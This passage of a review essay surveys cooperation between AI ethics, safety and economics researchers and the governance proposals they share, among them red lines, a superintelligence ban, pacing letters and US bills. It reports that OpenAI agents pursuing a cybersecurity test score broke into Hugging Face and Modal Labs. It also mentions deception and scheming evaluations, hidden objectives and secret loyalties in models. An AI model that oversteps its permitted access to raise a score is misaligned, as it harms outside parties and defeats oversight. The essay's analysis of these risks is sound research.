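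They also propose that each field borrow the other's methods. Ethics researchers could use interpretability tools to find where in a model a bias comes from. To decide which human values a model should follow, safety researchers could use participatory design, in which the people affected by a system help shape it.

Researchers have already tried both. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found ethics papers that study bias with autoencoders, which safety researchers use to pick out concepts inside a model. *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety*, by Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, describes a workshop at the university where Deep Ganguli of Anthropic presented an experiment with participation. Members of the public helped write a "constitution", a list of principles for a model, over the internet. A model trained on this list did modestly better on bias tests than one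 trained on a list written by researchers.

This is one of the few joint methods with a measured result, though the gain was small. Nathan Lambert of the research institute AI2 warned at the workshop that it is still unclear how to interpret the effects of this kind of training. The training also comes late in a model's development, so it may not remove biases the model picked up earlier from its data.

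### Sociotechnical safety

A model can pass every test and still fail the people who depend on it. Suppose a city's chatbot helps tenants apply for emergency rent support. Even if its advice is perfect, a tenant could lose her home because no caseworker reads her application. A test of the model would check whether it states the rules correctly. Sociotechnical safety researchers would evaluate the chatbot together with its users and the office behind it, including whether tenants understand the answers, whether a caseworker reads the applications, and whether tenants can appeal.

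At the Stanford workshop, Shalaleh Rismani of the Mila research institute recommended System Theoretic Process Analysis for such evaluations. Analysts begin with a loss they want to prevent, in this case an eviction, and work back through the decisions of the chatbot, the tenant and the caseworker that could lead to it. The method suits ethics researchers because it helps show who is accountable for each step, and it is familiar to safety engineers, who developed it.

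The organisers invited safety researchers and researchers on fairness and ethics, and a talk by Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT linked the two fields unusually directly. Safety researchers have long argued that a system which pursues an imperfect measure of success will sacrifice whatever the measure leaves out. Hadfield-Menell used the same formal argument to show why more people should take part in developing AI. For example, engineers might reward a telephone assistant for keeping calls short, and it might learn to hang up on callers who stammer. Someone with a stammer would probably notice the problem before the engineers did.

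Participants also identified neglected subjects. Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face said that environmental evaluations often count the carbon emitted in training and running models but overlook the energy and water needed to make the hardware. Community advocacy groups were missing from much of the safety literature, and it was unclear what part they should play. The workshop produced methods and research questions, which is reasonable for a first meeting, but no evidence yet that sociotechnical evaluation makes systems safer. The organisers planned further events.

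The field's boundaries are also vague. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left sociotechnical safety out of their comparison partly because they could not tell what the term means in practice or how the work differs from existing safety research. Studies can also take too long. Following a few hundred tenants through a benefits office could take a year, and by then the city might be using a different model.

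### The economists' agenda

Economists have gone further than the other communities in turning a list of questions into finished research, although mostly among themselves. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' research agenda sets out nine Grand Challenges for the economics of transformative AI (summarised in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Under its definition, AI is transformative if it makes total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, grow at least three to five times as fast as in the past. If productivity normally grew by 1% a year, it would double in about 70 years, and growth three to five times as fast would shorten that to between 14 and 23 years.

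Six of the nine challenges overlap with the other communities' work. Decision-making power includes the question of whether one AI system will dominate or many will compete, which matters to anyone worried about unaccountable companies or coups. Information flows is partly about how to reward people for producing accurate information. Geoeconomics includes questions about cyber warfare and critical infrastructure that security researchers would recognise, and income distribution includes the concern about displaced workers that ethics researchers share. Transition dynamics covers preparation for sudden unemployment, system failures and conflict, much as research on societal resilience does.

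Economists could contribute to the remaining overlap, on safety and alignment. A safety researcher may know how to test a model for dangerous abilities but not how to get companies to pay for the test. If a careful company spends $100 million on testing and a careless rival spends nothing, the careful one may lose customers to cheaper products. Economists can work out which taxes, liability rules or insurance requirements would remove that disadvantage. But the agenda also includes comparing the costs of safety with its economic benefits, and many ethics researchers would first want to know who bears the costs.

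The agenda's premise may be a bigger obstacle. An economist can work out what would follow from transformative AI without believing that it is likely. An ethics researcher who thinks it is very unlikely would see the same work as taking time away from addressing harm that people already suffer. The agenda therefore seems a more natural basis for cooperation with safety researchers than with ethics researchers.

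The results so far include the sixteen studies from the Stanford conference, which Agrawal and colleagues organised. In one, Athey and Morton find that workers in countries that import AI could both lose their jobs and pay monopoly prices to foreign suppliers. In another, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI could make central planning more efficient than markets, because it could collect local knowledge that only people like shopkeepers and farmers used to have. Control of the AI would then become very important. The studies analyse policies but do not recommend any, in line with the National Bureau of Economic Research's rules.

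The agenda's writers also helped edit a collection of 21 essays on the subject, published in December 2025, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2026). In 2026 they and the economist Tom Cunningham organised a public statement. The statement, quoted in Forbes (2026), calls on "economists, policymakers and technology leaders" to act now, but does not include ethics or safety researchers in that list.

The agenda has nevertheless reached readers outside economics. *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists, published a version in 2026. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, a guide on a forum popular with safety researchers, takes some of its open questions from the agenda. Neither publication is a joint project, but a safety researcher and an economist could use the published questions to start one.

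### What 53 technical experts would fund

A funder with limited money needs to know which joint research to support first. The most detailed ranking comes from *Expert Survey*. Between December 2024 and March 2025, a team led from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy asked 53 researchers to rate areas they knew from a list of 105 in AI reliability and security.

They gave each area two scores from 1 to 5. The importance score measured how strongly they agreed that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability score measured how strongly they agreed that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The team multiplied the two average scores to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25.

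| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Ratings per score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities appear as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3 to 4 |
| Tests of help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| Tests of deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
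| Tests of cyberattack abilities | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 4 |

The exact order means little with so few ratings. If one of the three people who gave forecasting a 5 for importance had given it a 4, its promise would have fallen to 19.8 and its rank to third. Another 29 areas received too few ratings to rank. The general preference for tests and monitoring over theory is more believable, because it appears across many areas. One of these areas, detecting hidden or unmeasured abilities, had sixteen ratings and still came sixth.

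The experts also considered several kinds of security engineering important but hard to advance with $10 million. Access control, for instance, scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability. Irregular, an AI security company, reached a similar conclusion in an agenda it wrote with the research organisation RAND and others. According to its *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026), which presents the agenda, the most important priorities tend to need large institutions, government action or deep technical research, while the most cost-effective ones are basic shared resources, such as common assessment procedures and incident response plans. These resources look like good candidates for joint work, since safety researchers also need common tests and incident reports.

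The survey does not represent all four communities. Of the experts who described their background, 84% specialised in machine learning or computer science and only 7% in public policy or governance, although the conference abstract calls the full group "diverse". The team deliberately left out governance and sociotechnical research, and acknowledges that views on privacy and fairness may be underrepresented. The definition of severe harm also puts many subjects in AI ethics at a disadvantage. A hiring program that cost 10,000 applicants $5,000 each would do $50 million of damage and cause no deaths, so preventing it would not count as important.

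Even so, some of the ratings concern subjects that ethics researchers study. Managing conflicts between values ranked tenth. Respondents also warned that monitoring AI agents could resemble ordinary surveillance, and wanted funders to favour systems outside direct government control. A joint project on monitoring could start with that concern, instead of leaving it for ethics researchers to raise after engineers have built the system.

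Meetings that combine fields can produce such priorities without a survey. In April 2026 the US National Academies planned to bring cybersecurity and AI experts together, at the request of the National Science Foundation, to identify research priorities for securing AI systems. The programme, *Securing AI Systems* (2026), covers which existing cybersecurity tools experts can adapt and which problems are new. This cooperation is narrower than joining safety and ethics, and probably easier, because cybersecurity and AI experts already agree on what a successful attack looks like.

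### The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) has tried to give the fields a permanent meeting place. The Civic Tech Field Guide, a directory of public-interest technology projects, dates IASEAI's founding to 2025. IASEAI held its first conference on 6 and 7 February that year at the Paris headquarters of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Attendance was free but by invitation, and the organisers sought people from universities, civil society, industry, the media and government.

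The conference ended with a ten-point call to action for policymakers, researchers and industry leaders, according to the Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025). The association issued it just before governments met in the same city for the AI Action Summit. It is unclear whether any officials acted on it.

The second conference was held at UNESCO's headquarters in Paris in February 2026. More than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm On AI Safety*. The conference papers appear in proceedings from AAAI Press, the publishing arm of a large association of AI researchers. This matters for young academics, who need publications.

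Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh name the association as an example of a "hybrid community". Roytburg and Miller, who presented their network study at the second conference, also praise it, but point out that its call for papers tends to separate safety and ethics into different tracks. The Rutgers AI Ethics Lab describes a session on human values and social norms that included talks on human rights, AI governance and democratic values, which are much closer to ethics and policy than to technical safety.

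Other parts of the programme spanned several tracks. On 26 February the association hosted the first workshop on AI, Manipulation and Information Integrity (AIMII), and the call for abstracts invited posters and short talks. A psychologist who studies persuasion, a security researcher who traces fake accounts and a safety researcher who tests models for deception could all have applied. The organisers built the workshop around a problem instead of a field, which is close to what Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend.

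The association therefore seems to combine parallel tracks with some shared ones. Its proceedings might show whether people from different fields worked together afterwards, which attendance figures cannot. Someone could use the authors' earlier publications to identify their fields, then compare the share of papers with authors from different fields at IASEAI with the shares at the AIES and FAccT conferences. If the share were no higher at IASEAI, the fields would have gained a common venue but not yet much common research.

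## Proposals for joint governance

Conferences can bring ethicists and security researchers together but can't make companies open their models to either group, as governments can. Since 2024, researchers, campaigners and AI company employees have asked governments to gather evidence, supervise the leading developers, prohibit some systems, prepare to slow AI research down, or help society cope with future AI. The proponents disagree about how capable AI will become, but several proposals include the same measures.

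### Rules that produce evidence

In July 2025 the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and 19 others published *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* in the journal *Science*. Most of them are computer scientists, including Arvind Narayanan, a sceptic about superintelligence, and Dawn Song, who served on the committee behind the first Singapore agenda. The sociologist Alondra Nelson and two legal scholars are also co-authors.

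Bommasani's group points out that the evidence is strong for some harms, such as scams, abusive images and biased decisions. The evidence is partial for others, including mass job losses, AI-assisted biological attacks and loss of control, and experts' predictions about these differ widely. The group therefore wants rules that produce more evidence. It proposes that governments encourage outside testing before a model's release, make companies disclose more about their safety practices to the public as well as to regulators, and collect reports of harm after release.

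The group also wants legal protection for independent researchers. To find out how easily criminals could misuse a model, a researcher may have to jailbreak it, which violates many companies' terms of service. The company could then ban or sue her.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes the main objection, that setting the standard of proof too high can become an excuse for doing nothing. Bommasani's group concedes the danger and gives the example of tobacco companies, which used inconclusive studies to hold off regulation. The two sides are fairly close, since both want governments to start by making AI risks easier to study. The harder problem is how to get evidence about a disaster that happens only once. An incident database would soon show that a chatbot gives bad medical advice, but it might contain nothing useful before the first AI-assisted epidemic.

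Eight of the 20 had also worked on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), as had Deborah Raji, who led the study of AI products that do not work. Three months after that report, California passed a law that protects whistleblowers and requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

Bommasani's group had also called for bodies that establish what scientists agree on. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, take on this role, though economists and ethicists might feel like outsiders there. The United Nations now has a broader scientific panel of 40 members, led by Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. According to Brookings, the panel's first report, in July 2026, covered the economy, human rights and democracy as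 well as security. The panel's leaders declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

### Oversight of frontier developers

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) call for much stricter rules for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. *Science* published the final version in May 2024. Most of the 25 researchers who wrote it work on machine learning, but the group also includes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield.

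"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" proposes that governments require incident reports, protect whistleblowers and monitor the use of supercomputers. Outside auditors would get full access to a model from the start of its development, including permission to retrain it. Marks and colleagues' experiment on hidden objectives suggests that such access matters. Companies would be legally responsible for harm they could have foreseen and prevented. The paper also recommends that governments be ready to license or stop the development of exceptionally capable systems.

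Developers would also have to make a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risks are acceptable. This would put the burden of proof on the developer rather than the regulator. For example, a developer might claim that its model cannot break into a power company's network, present the results of tests by professional hackers, and specify what result would prove the claim wrong. Aircraft makers already have to do something similar.

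Bengio and colleagues proposed rules that people could support even if they disagree about the future of AI. Strict requirements would take effect only when AI reached certain capabilities. Suppose a requirement would cost a company $1 billion, but only if its model could attack a well-defended network without human help. Someone who sees a 5% chance of the model gaining that ability expects the rule to cost $50 million. Someone who sees an 80% chance expects it to cost $800 million but probably thinks the money well spent, so both could vote for the rule.

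The main weakness of licensing is that current tests, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out. A developer might therefore be unable to make a convincing safety case even for a harmless model. The regulator would have to block the model or accept a weak argument, and companies would press hard for acceptance. Licensing could also entrench the largest companies, as opponents of concentrated power fear.

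The researchers also wanted companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. Some of that money would go to subjects that ethics researchers study, such as bias and the values of the many populations that AI affects.

Within days of the paper's publication, leading developers promised at the Seoul summit to define intolerable risks and say how they would respond. These promises resemble the paper's interim proposal for "if-then" commitments, but the paper probably did not cause them, because the summit had been in preparation for months. Governments have since moved away from strict oversight. Brookings reports that a US executive order of June 2026 lets developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, and expressly rules out mandatory licensing. The European Union has postponed its AI Act's requirements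 for high-risk systems by 16 months.

### Red lines and a ban on superintelligence

In September 2025, campaigners asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines for both the uses and the behaviour of AI. Their *Global Call for AI Red Lines* has more than 300 prominent signatories from all four research communities. They include the economists Daron Acemoglu, Joseph Stiglitz and Oliver Hart; Kate Crawford, a well-known critic of the AI industry's social harms; the safety researcher Stuart Russell; and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer. The organisers stressed in *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) that support had spread beyond AI scientists to people in economics, human rights and diplomacy.

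The signatories agreed that governments should draw red lines, but not on where to draw them. The organisers offer examples without asking anyone to endorse them. Some concern what people do with AI, such as letting it launch nuclear weapons, using it for mass surveillance, or having it pose as a human. Others concern what AI systems can do, such as copying themselves without permission.

These rules will be hard to write. One example rule would forbid systems that are demonstrably more persuasive than human experts if someone uses them to manipulate large populations. AI has already beaten elite debaters in written conversations, so in practice applying the rule would depend on proving manipulation, which is difficult because investigators seldom know whether a campaign changed anyone's mind.

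The organisers report that the same six dangers emerged "independently" at workshops in five countries: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation, and harm to children. This is weaker evidence of convergence than it sounds, because the campaign convened the workshops and its own examples cover all six. The signatories named unemployment as a risk, but it is not among the six. A red line against it would be difficult to draw, because it would have to specify how many jobs are too many to replace.

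The main obstacle is the United States. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes it as the only country to push back against cooperation at a United Nations meeting, where the White House adviser Michael Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. China supported a global framework. According to the UN panel's report, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, so a treaty without it would leave out most of that power. The campaign's organisers note that determined countries banned anti-personnel mines without the largest military powers, but those countries could at least destroy their own mines. By early December 2026, with less than four weeks to the deadline, governments had not reached the agreement the campaign wanted.

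A second proposal is to ban the development of superintelligence, AI that would far surpass people at almost all mental work. The Future of Life Institute called for the ban in a statement published in October 2025. The ban would remain until scientists broadly agreed that such systems would be safe and controllable and the public strongly supported them. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* lists Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians from the left and right among the signatories, and the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* quotes Prince Harry. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the newsletter appeared.

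The public may well agree with them. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger thezvi, cites the organisers' own poll, in which 64% supported the statement and 5% preferred the status quo. However, respondents did not have to choose which of today's products to give up.

Sceptics who consider superintelligence impossible would lose nothing from a ban, so in principle they could sign too. Some refuse because they think a ban would lend credibility to the companies' boasts. A ban is also hard to draft because nobody knows in advance which training run would produce superintelligence, so a law has to cover earlier systems as well. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would outlaw superintelligence and systems that show listed "precursor" traits. *Reason* magazine objected in a November headline that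 the bill would criminalise today's AI. A narrower definition would avoid that problem, but the ban might then apply too late.

### Preparing to slow down

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) reports. They were worried about AI that does AI research. Their letter, "Pacing the Frontier", calls for the means to slow down if that becomes necessary, but not for an immediate pause.

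SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported a higher count the next day, and Willison (2026) later found 1,324. Only company employees could sign, so the count doesn't measure support among ethicists or economists. The signatures do show that many people who build these systems want a way to slow them down, which was much less clear when the 2023 pause letter appeared.

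A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed the attack on Hugging Face. Its agents, which were trying to improve their score on a cybersecurity test, had also broken into a second company, Modal Labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused its model training. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might have to slow development so that society could prepare.

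The main objection, which appears in Axios's headline, is that a company that slows down alone loses customers and influence to its rivals. States that build autonomous weapons face the same dilemma. The tools the signatories want could partly address this by including ways for one company to check that another has really stopped. This would be hard because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions, and an inspector would have to tell the two apart without learning the company's secrets.

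Open-weight models are a further problem because people can keep improving them after the original developer stops. Willison describes another letter, from July 2026, in which companies defended such models as part of a long tradition of building on earlier work. Anthropic did not sign it but said it had never advocated a ban. Skeptics could also point out that a slowdown might protect the large laboratories' lead over smaller competitors.

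OpenAI endorsed the general aim. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the company said that the world might at some point need to slow the most advanced development and that it hoped to help build the tools to do so, but it did not say what would persuade it to use them.

### Resilience and institutional reform

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) think that people concentrate too much on the models. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the speed of that transformation depends mainly on how fast people and organisations change. The essay, published in November 2026, announces a new research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, and builds on the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*,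 in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet.

The essay contrasts two mistakes. One is to assume that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle, an assumption Kapoor and colleagues attribute to many AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics. The other is to treat existing institutions as fixed and make AI fit around them. In the essay's example from medicine, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years. Most people either dismiss this delay or treat it as proof that AI will change little. Kapoor and colleagues ask whether regulators could make trials faster without making them less safe.

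Their proposal sets out a direction for policy more than a list of laws. They want governments to reform institutions and prepare for AI failures and misuse, because they expect powerful models to remain widely available whatever the leading companies do. In *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, Neely (2026) objects that organisations reforming in a hurry can remove controls and later regret it. For example, a rule that delays a useful drug by two years may also stop a dangerous one.

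Bengio and colleagues raise a more serious objection. They also support resilience, but they expect sufficiently capable AI to get around defences designed by people. Society would then need AI to defend it, and could not rely on that AI until researchers had learned to align it. On this view, resilience gives researchers more time to work on alignment but cannot replace that work.

The disagreement depends partly on whether AI can take over open-ended research, where nobody can simply check an answer. Kapoor and colleagues report that, in their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected papers that the best AI agents had produced. The team plans to repeat the tests with newer models. If the agents start to succeed, institutions may have much less time to adapt than the essay assumes. The essay is too recent to have influenced any law.

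### The measures that recur

The proposals that Hinton and Narayanan signed share practical measures, although Hinton fears that AI will escape human control and Narayanan expects human institutions to set its pace. Outside testing is the most common measure. Bommasani's group, Bengio and colleagues, and the organisers of the red lines campaign all want it, although they would give the testers different powers. The first two groups also want incident reporting. Bengio and colleagues want protection for whistleblowers inside companies, while Bommasani's group would protect independent researchers outside them. Bengio and colleagues also support liability, as have the signatories of the pause letter and their critics, Gebru and colleagues, since 2023.

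People with opposite expectations can support these measures without first persuading each other. An ethics researcher expects incident reports to reveal discrimination, and a safety researcher expects them to reveal agents that ignore instructions. They would still have to decide what counts as an incident. Bommasani's group notes that there are no precise standards for who must report what, or to whom. If companies had to report only deaths and losses above $1 million, they would not have to report a program that wrongly refused 500 people a $1,000 benefit each.

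The table shows whether each of the four measures would help with the main shared hazards. "Partly" means that a measure would help with only some forms of the hazard, or only in favourable conditions.

| Hazard | Incident reporting | Outside testing | Whistleblower protection | Liability | Does any common measure address it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable AI in critical systems | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
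| Manipulation and false information | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Concentration of power | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Military AI | No | No | No | No | **No** |
| Lost jobs and bargaining power | No | No | No | No | **No** |

All four measures suit unreliable products. If a diagnostic system misses tumours, testers can find the fault, an employee can reveal that the company knew about it, hospitals can report the failures, and patients can sue. Manipulation is harder to address, because a user may never notice it and would struggle to prove in court that a chatbot changed her vote. But auditors can ask a chatbot the same political questions every month, and an employee can expose secret instructions.

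The measures that these proposals share could help expose attempts to concentrate power. Testers might find a secret loyalty in a model, and an employee might reveal who ordered it. These measures would not reduce a company's share of the cloud computing market. Competition law could, but it is not among them.

The four measures would be hard to apply to armed forces, which classify their failures and rarely let outsiders inspect their weapons. Bengio and colleagues list the exclusion of military systems among the flaws of existing rules, but do not explain how auditors would gain access to them. A red line against autonomous weapons would help more, but the UN talks have not produced one. American policy has moved towards fewer outside limits. A presidential memorandum of June 2026, which Brookings summarises, orders the government to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly restrict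 how it uses their products.

Lost bargaining power is missing for a different reason. An AI system that replaces 10,000 accountants may pass every test, harm no customer and break no law, so there is no incident to report and nobody to sue. Guggenheim (2026) reported in *AI & Tech Brief* that in July 2026 more than 200 economists and prominent AI figures made a separate call for measures against economic disruption. Acemoglu, who has long doubted that AI will do much for productivity, told Guggenheim that it would probably displace 10% of jobs within a decade. Remedies such as taxes, shared ownership or limits on deployment require choices about who pays, which probably explains why they are harder to put in a document that everyone can sign.

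### The United Nations consultation of 2026

The United Nations consulted a wider range of groups than scientists and campaigners in the six months before its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Compare the Cloud's *UN launches global AI governance dialogue, giving developing nations equal standing* lists civil society, academia and the private sector among the groups that chose safety. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also scored highly, according to Brookings.

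The split between governments and companies may be smaller than it looks. The form filled in by the technology trade association CCIA (2026) let respondents tick up to four of seven themes as priorities. If everyone had ticked four at random, each theme would have appeared on about 57% of the forms. Governments and companies could both have ticked safety and capacity-building, as CCIA did, and still have ranked different themes first by a small margin. Without percentages, the rankings don't show how far apart the groups are.

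"Safety" was also a broad choice. The form listed it as "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI", which could attract someone worried about extinction, hackers or unreliable benefit programs. CCIA suggested grouping this theme with human rights and transparency under the single heading of AI safety. The consultation is therefore good evidence that many groups want AI to be safer, but only weakly suggests that they fear the same thing.

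The two priorities can support each other. A country with no specialists cannot test a model and must rely on what the developer or a foreign government says about it. According to a UN transcript, Costa Rica proposed at the Dialogue that before the next session countries agree on common terms and compatible incident reports, and work towards accepting one another's tests and audits. A small country could then use a test done elsewhere, if it had enough expertise to judge whether the test was sound.

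Delegations from 163 countries and more than 1,000 organisations attended the Dialogue, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The co-chairs' summary lists four areas of "emerging convergence", according to UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Two of them are that countries need the ability to develop and govern AI, not just access to it, and that gaps in computing power, data and skills determine who benefits. These conclusions are closer to the governments' first priority than to everyone else's. The General Assembly has so far provided for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

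### Bills before the US Congress

Because the United States has most of the largest AI supercomputers and rejects global rules, its domestic law may matter more than an international declaration. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which had become law by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They therefore all include external testing, the measure with the broadest support among researchers.

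The federal proposals differ in how much they would require of developers. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, much as Bengio and colleagues recommended for exceptionally capable systems. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would station government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. The victim of an incident like the one at Hugging Face could seek compensation without showing that anyone at OpenAI had intended the attack.

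The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow, which is close to what the employees requested in July. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so they would not apply until the middle of 2028 even if Congress passed the act in January 2027.

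## Whether the agreement is superficial or strategic

Three bills before Congress would set up evaluations of advanced AI, which ethics and safety researchers both want. Critics doubt that this shared goal means the two communities have settled their dispute. Some think the agreement is only verbal, while others think one community has imposed its terms on the rest, or that companies exploit the appearance of unity.

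### One word with two meanings

*Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) distinguishes two meanings of "safety" in AI policy. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights used the word much as safety engineers do. Making a system safe meant limiting the data it uses, having independent institutions audit the company, and preventing harms such as discrimination. The other meaning is preventing advanced AI from causing a catastrophe such as human extinction. A senator who promises "safe AI" can therefore appeal to both civil rights lawyers and people who fear extinction without saying which policies she will vote for.

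Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found the same problem in research, where ethics and safety papers often share a topic but not a purpose. They also warn that people can cite the other field's concerns as "rhetorical cover" without changing their own methods or priorities.

One reply is to formally define AI safety in the broad sense. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues that the field should cover every effort to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including work on bias, misinformation and privacy. On this view, people should judge each effort on its merits, whichever community it comes from. Building safety similarly covers both fire and falling masonry, although different specialists deal with them.

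Some people object to this broad meaning for the opposite reason. Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* quotes the investor Mike Solana, who calls it a "purposeful confusion of terms" to use one word for human extinction and for a lack of diversity in AI-generated pictures. Solana has a point, because a broad definition makes agreement easier but less informative. Almost everyone wants to prevent harm, so two people who agree on that may agree on little else.

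The ambiguity matters much less once people discuss a particular rule. If a law requires developers to report every injury their product causes, a civil rights lawyer and a safety researcher will understand it much the same way.

### Who sets the terms

In July 2023, Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on large AI models and was planning its first AI safety summit. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, a *Science* editorial, Lazar and Nelson (2023) warned that the emerging technical agenda could not answer the most important questions. Engineers can study whether a chatbot follows instructions, but not who should give those instructions or what happens to people harmed by them. Lazar and Nelson wanted researchers to study AI together with the institutions and people around it.

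In November 2023 the American vice president, Kamala Harris, called on governments to address AI's threats to individuals and communities as well as to humanity. In *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, Brian Chen (2023) of the research institute Data & Society criticised the speech for still anchoring policymaking to "safe AI", even though it mentioned present harms. On this view, ethics researchers had got their subjects onto the agenda, but under a label that other people had chosen.

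*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) explains how one group could become so influential. It describes AI safety as an epistemic community, a group with its own shared values and ways of producing knowledge. The community maintains itself through web forums, career advice, AI forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. For example, a student might join a reading group, get career advice on a forum, win an essay prize, and then take a job at an AI company or advise a government. The people who recruited her may also have chosen the questions she works on and judged her answers.

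Money helped too. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, the grant-making body of a cryptocurrency exchange, funded many of the community's organisations. The community survived after the exchange went bankrupt and the fund closed.

This is good evidence of how safety researchers gained influence, but it does not show that their conclusions are wrong. Ahmed and colleagues deliberately studied only one community, so they cannot show that ethics research is more open to outsiders. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* takes a more mixed view, suggesting that researchers who built their own intellectual community avoided academia's problems but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

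The critics have since gained some influence over the terms of the agreement. Nelson has advised the International AI Safety Report, and Lazar co-organised the Stanford workshop on sociotechnical safety. But few ethicists or economists contributed to the Singapore research agendas, so the criticism still applies to those agendas, though less to the proposals for regulation.

### Gebru and Torres on incompatible worldviews

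Better definitions and fairer committees may not help if two communities want different futures. Gebru and Torres (2024) make this case against the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, most of which promise a radically improved humanity or a vast future population. Gebru and Torres trace these movements to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, which tried to "improve" people by controlling who had children. They argue that eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes remain common in the movement to build AGI, and that its members use the language of safety to evade accountability.

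Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that does not depend on this history. Engineers can test a bridge because they know what loads it has to carry. But AGI is supposed to do almost anything, so nobody can list the conditions under which it has to work. According to Jaiswal's (2025) summary of the paper, Gebru and Torres conclude that nobody can make a system with undefined applications safe. If they are right, the communities could not settle on "safe AGI" as a compromise.

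The engineering argument is stronger because current tests cannot reliably rule out dangerous abilities even in existing models. The historical argument shows where some influential ideas came from, but it has little bearing on the views of an engineer who tests chatbots and has never heard of cosmism. Bristow and colleagues, who reject the division into two camps, warn that sorting people this way leaves fewer "surprising validators", people whose support carries weight because others expected them to disagree.

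Gebru and Torres recommend that researchers build systems for well-defined tasks instead of AGI. The Future of Life Institute asked for something close to this in its 2025 statement against superintelligence, although Gebru had called the ideology behind the institute's earlier letter dangerous.

Even so, the two sides could support the same ban for decades and then disagree about ending it. The institute would lift the ban once scientists and the public were satisfied, whereas Gebru and Torres's argument implies that no test could show such a system to be safe.

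### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harm

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday "when AI poses risks today". Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, replied that an improbable risk can deserve serious attention if the possible harm is large enough. But that does not address the practical worry that people's attention is limited.

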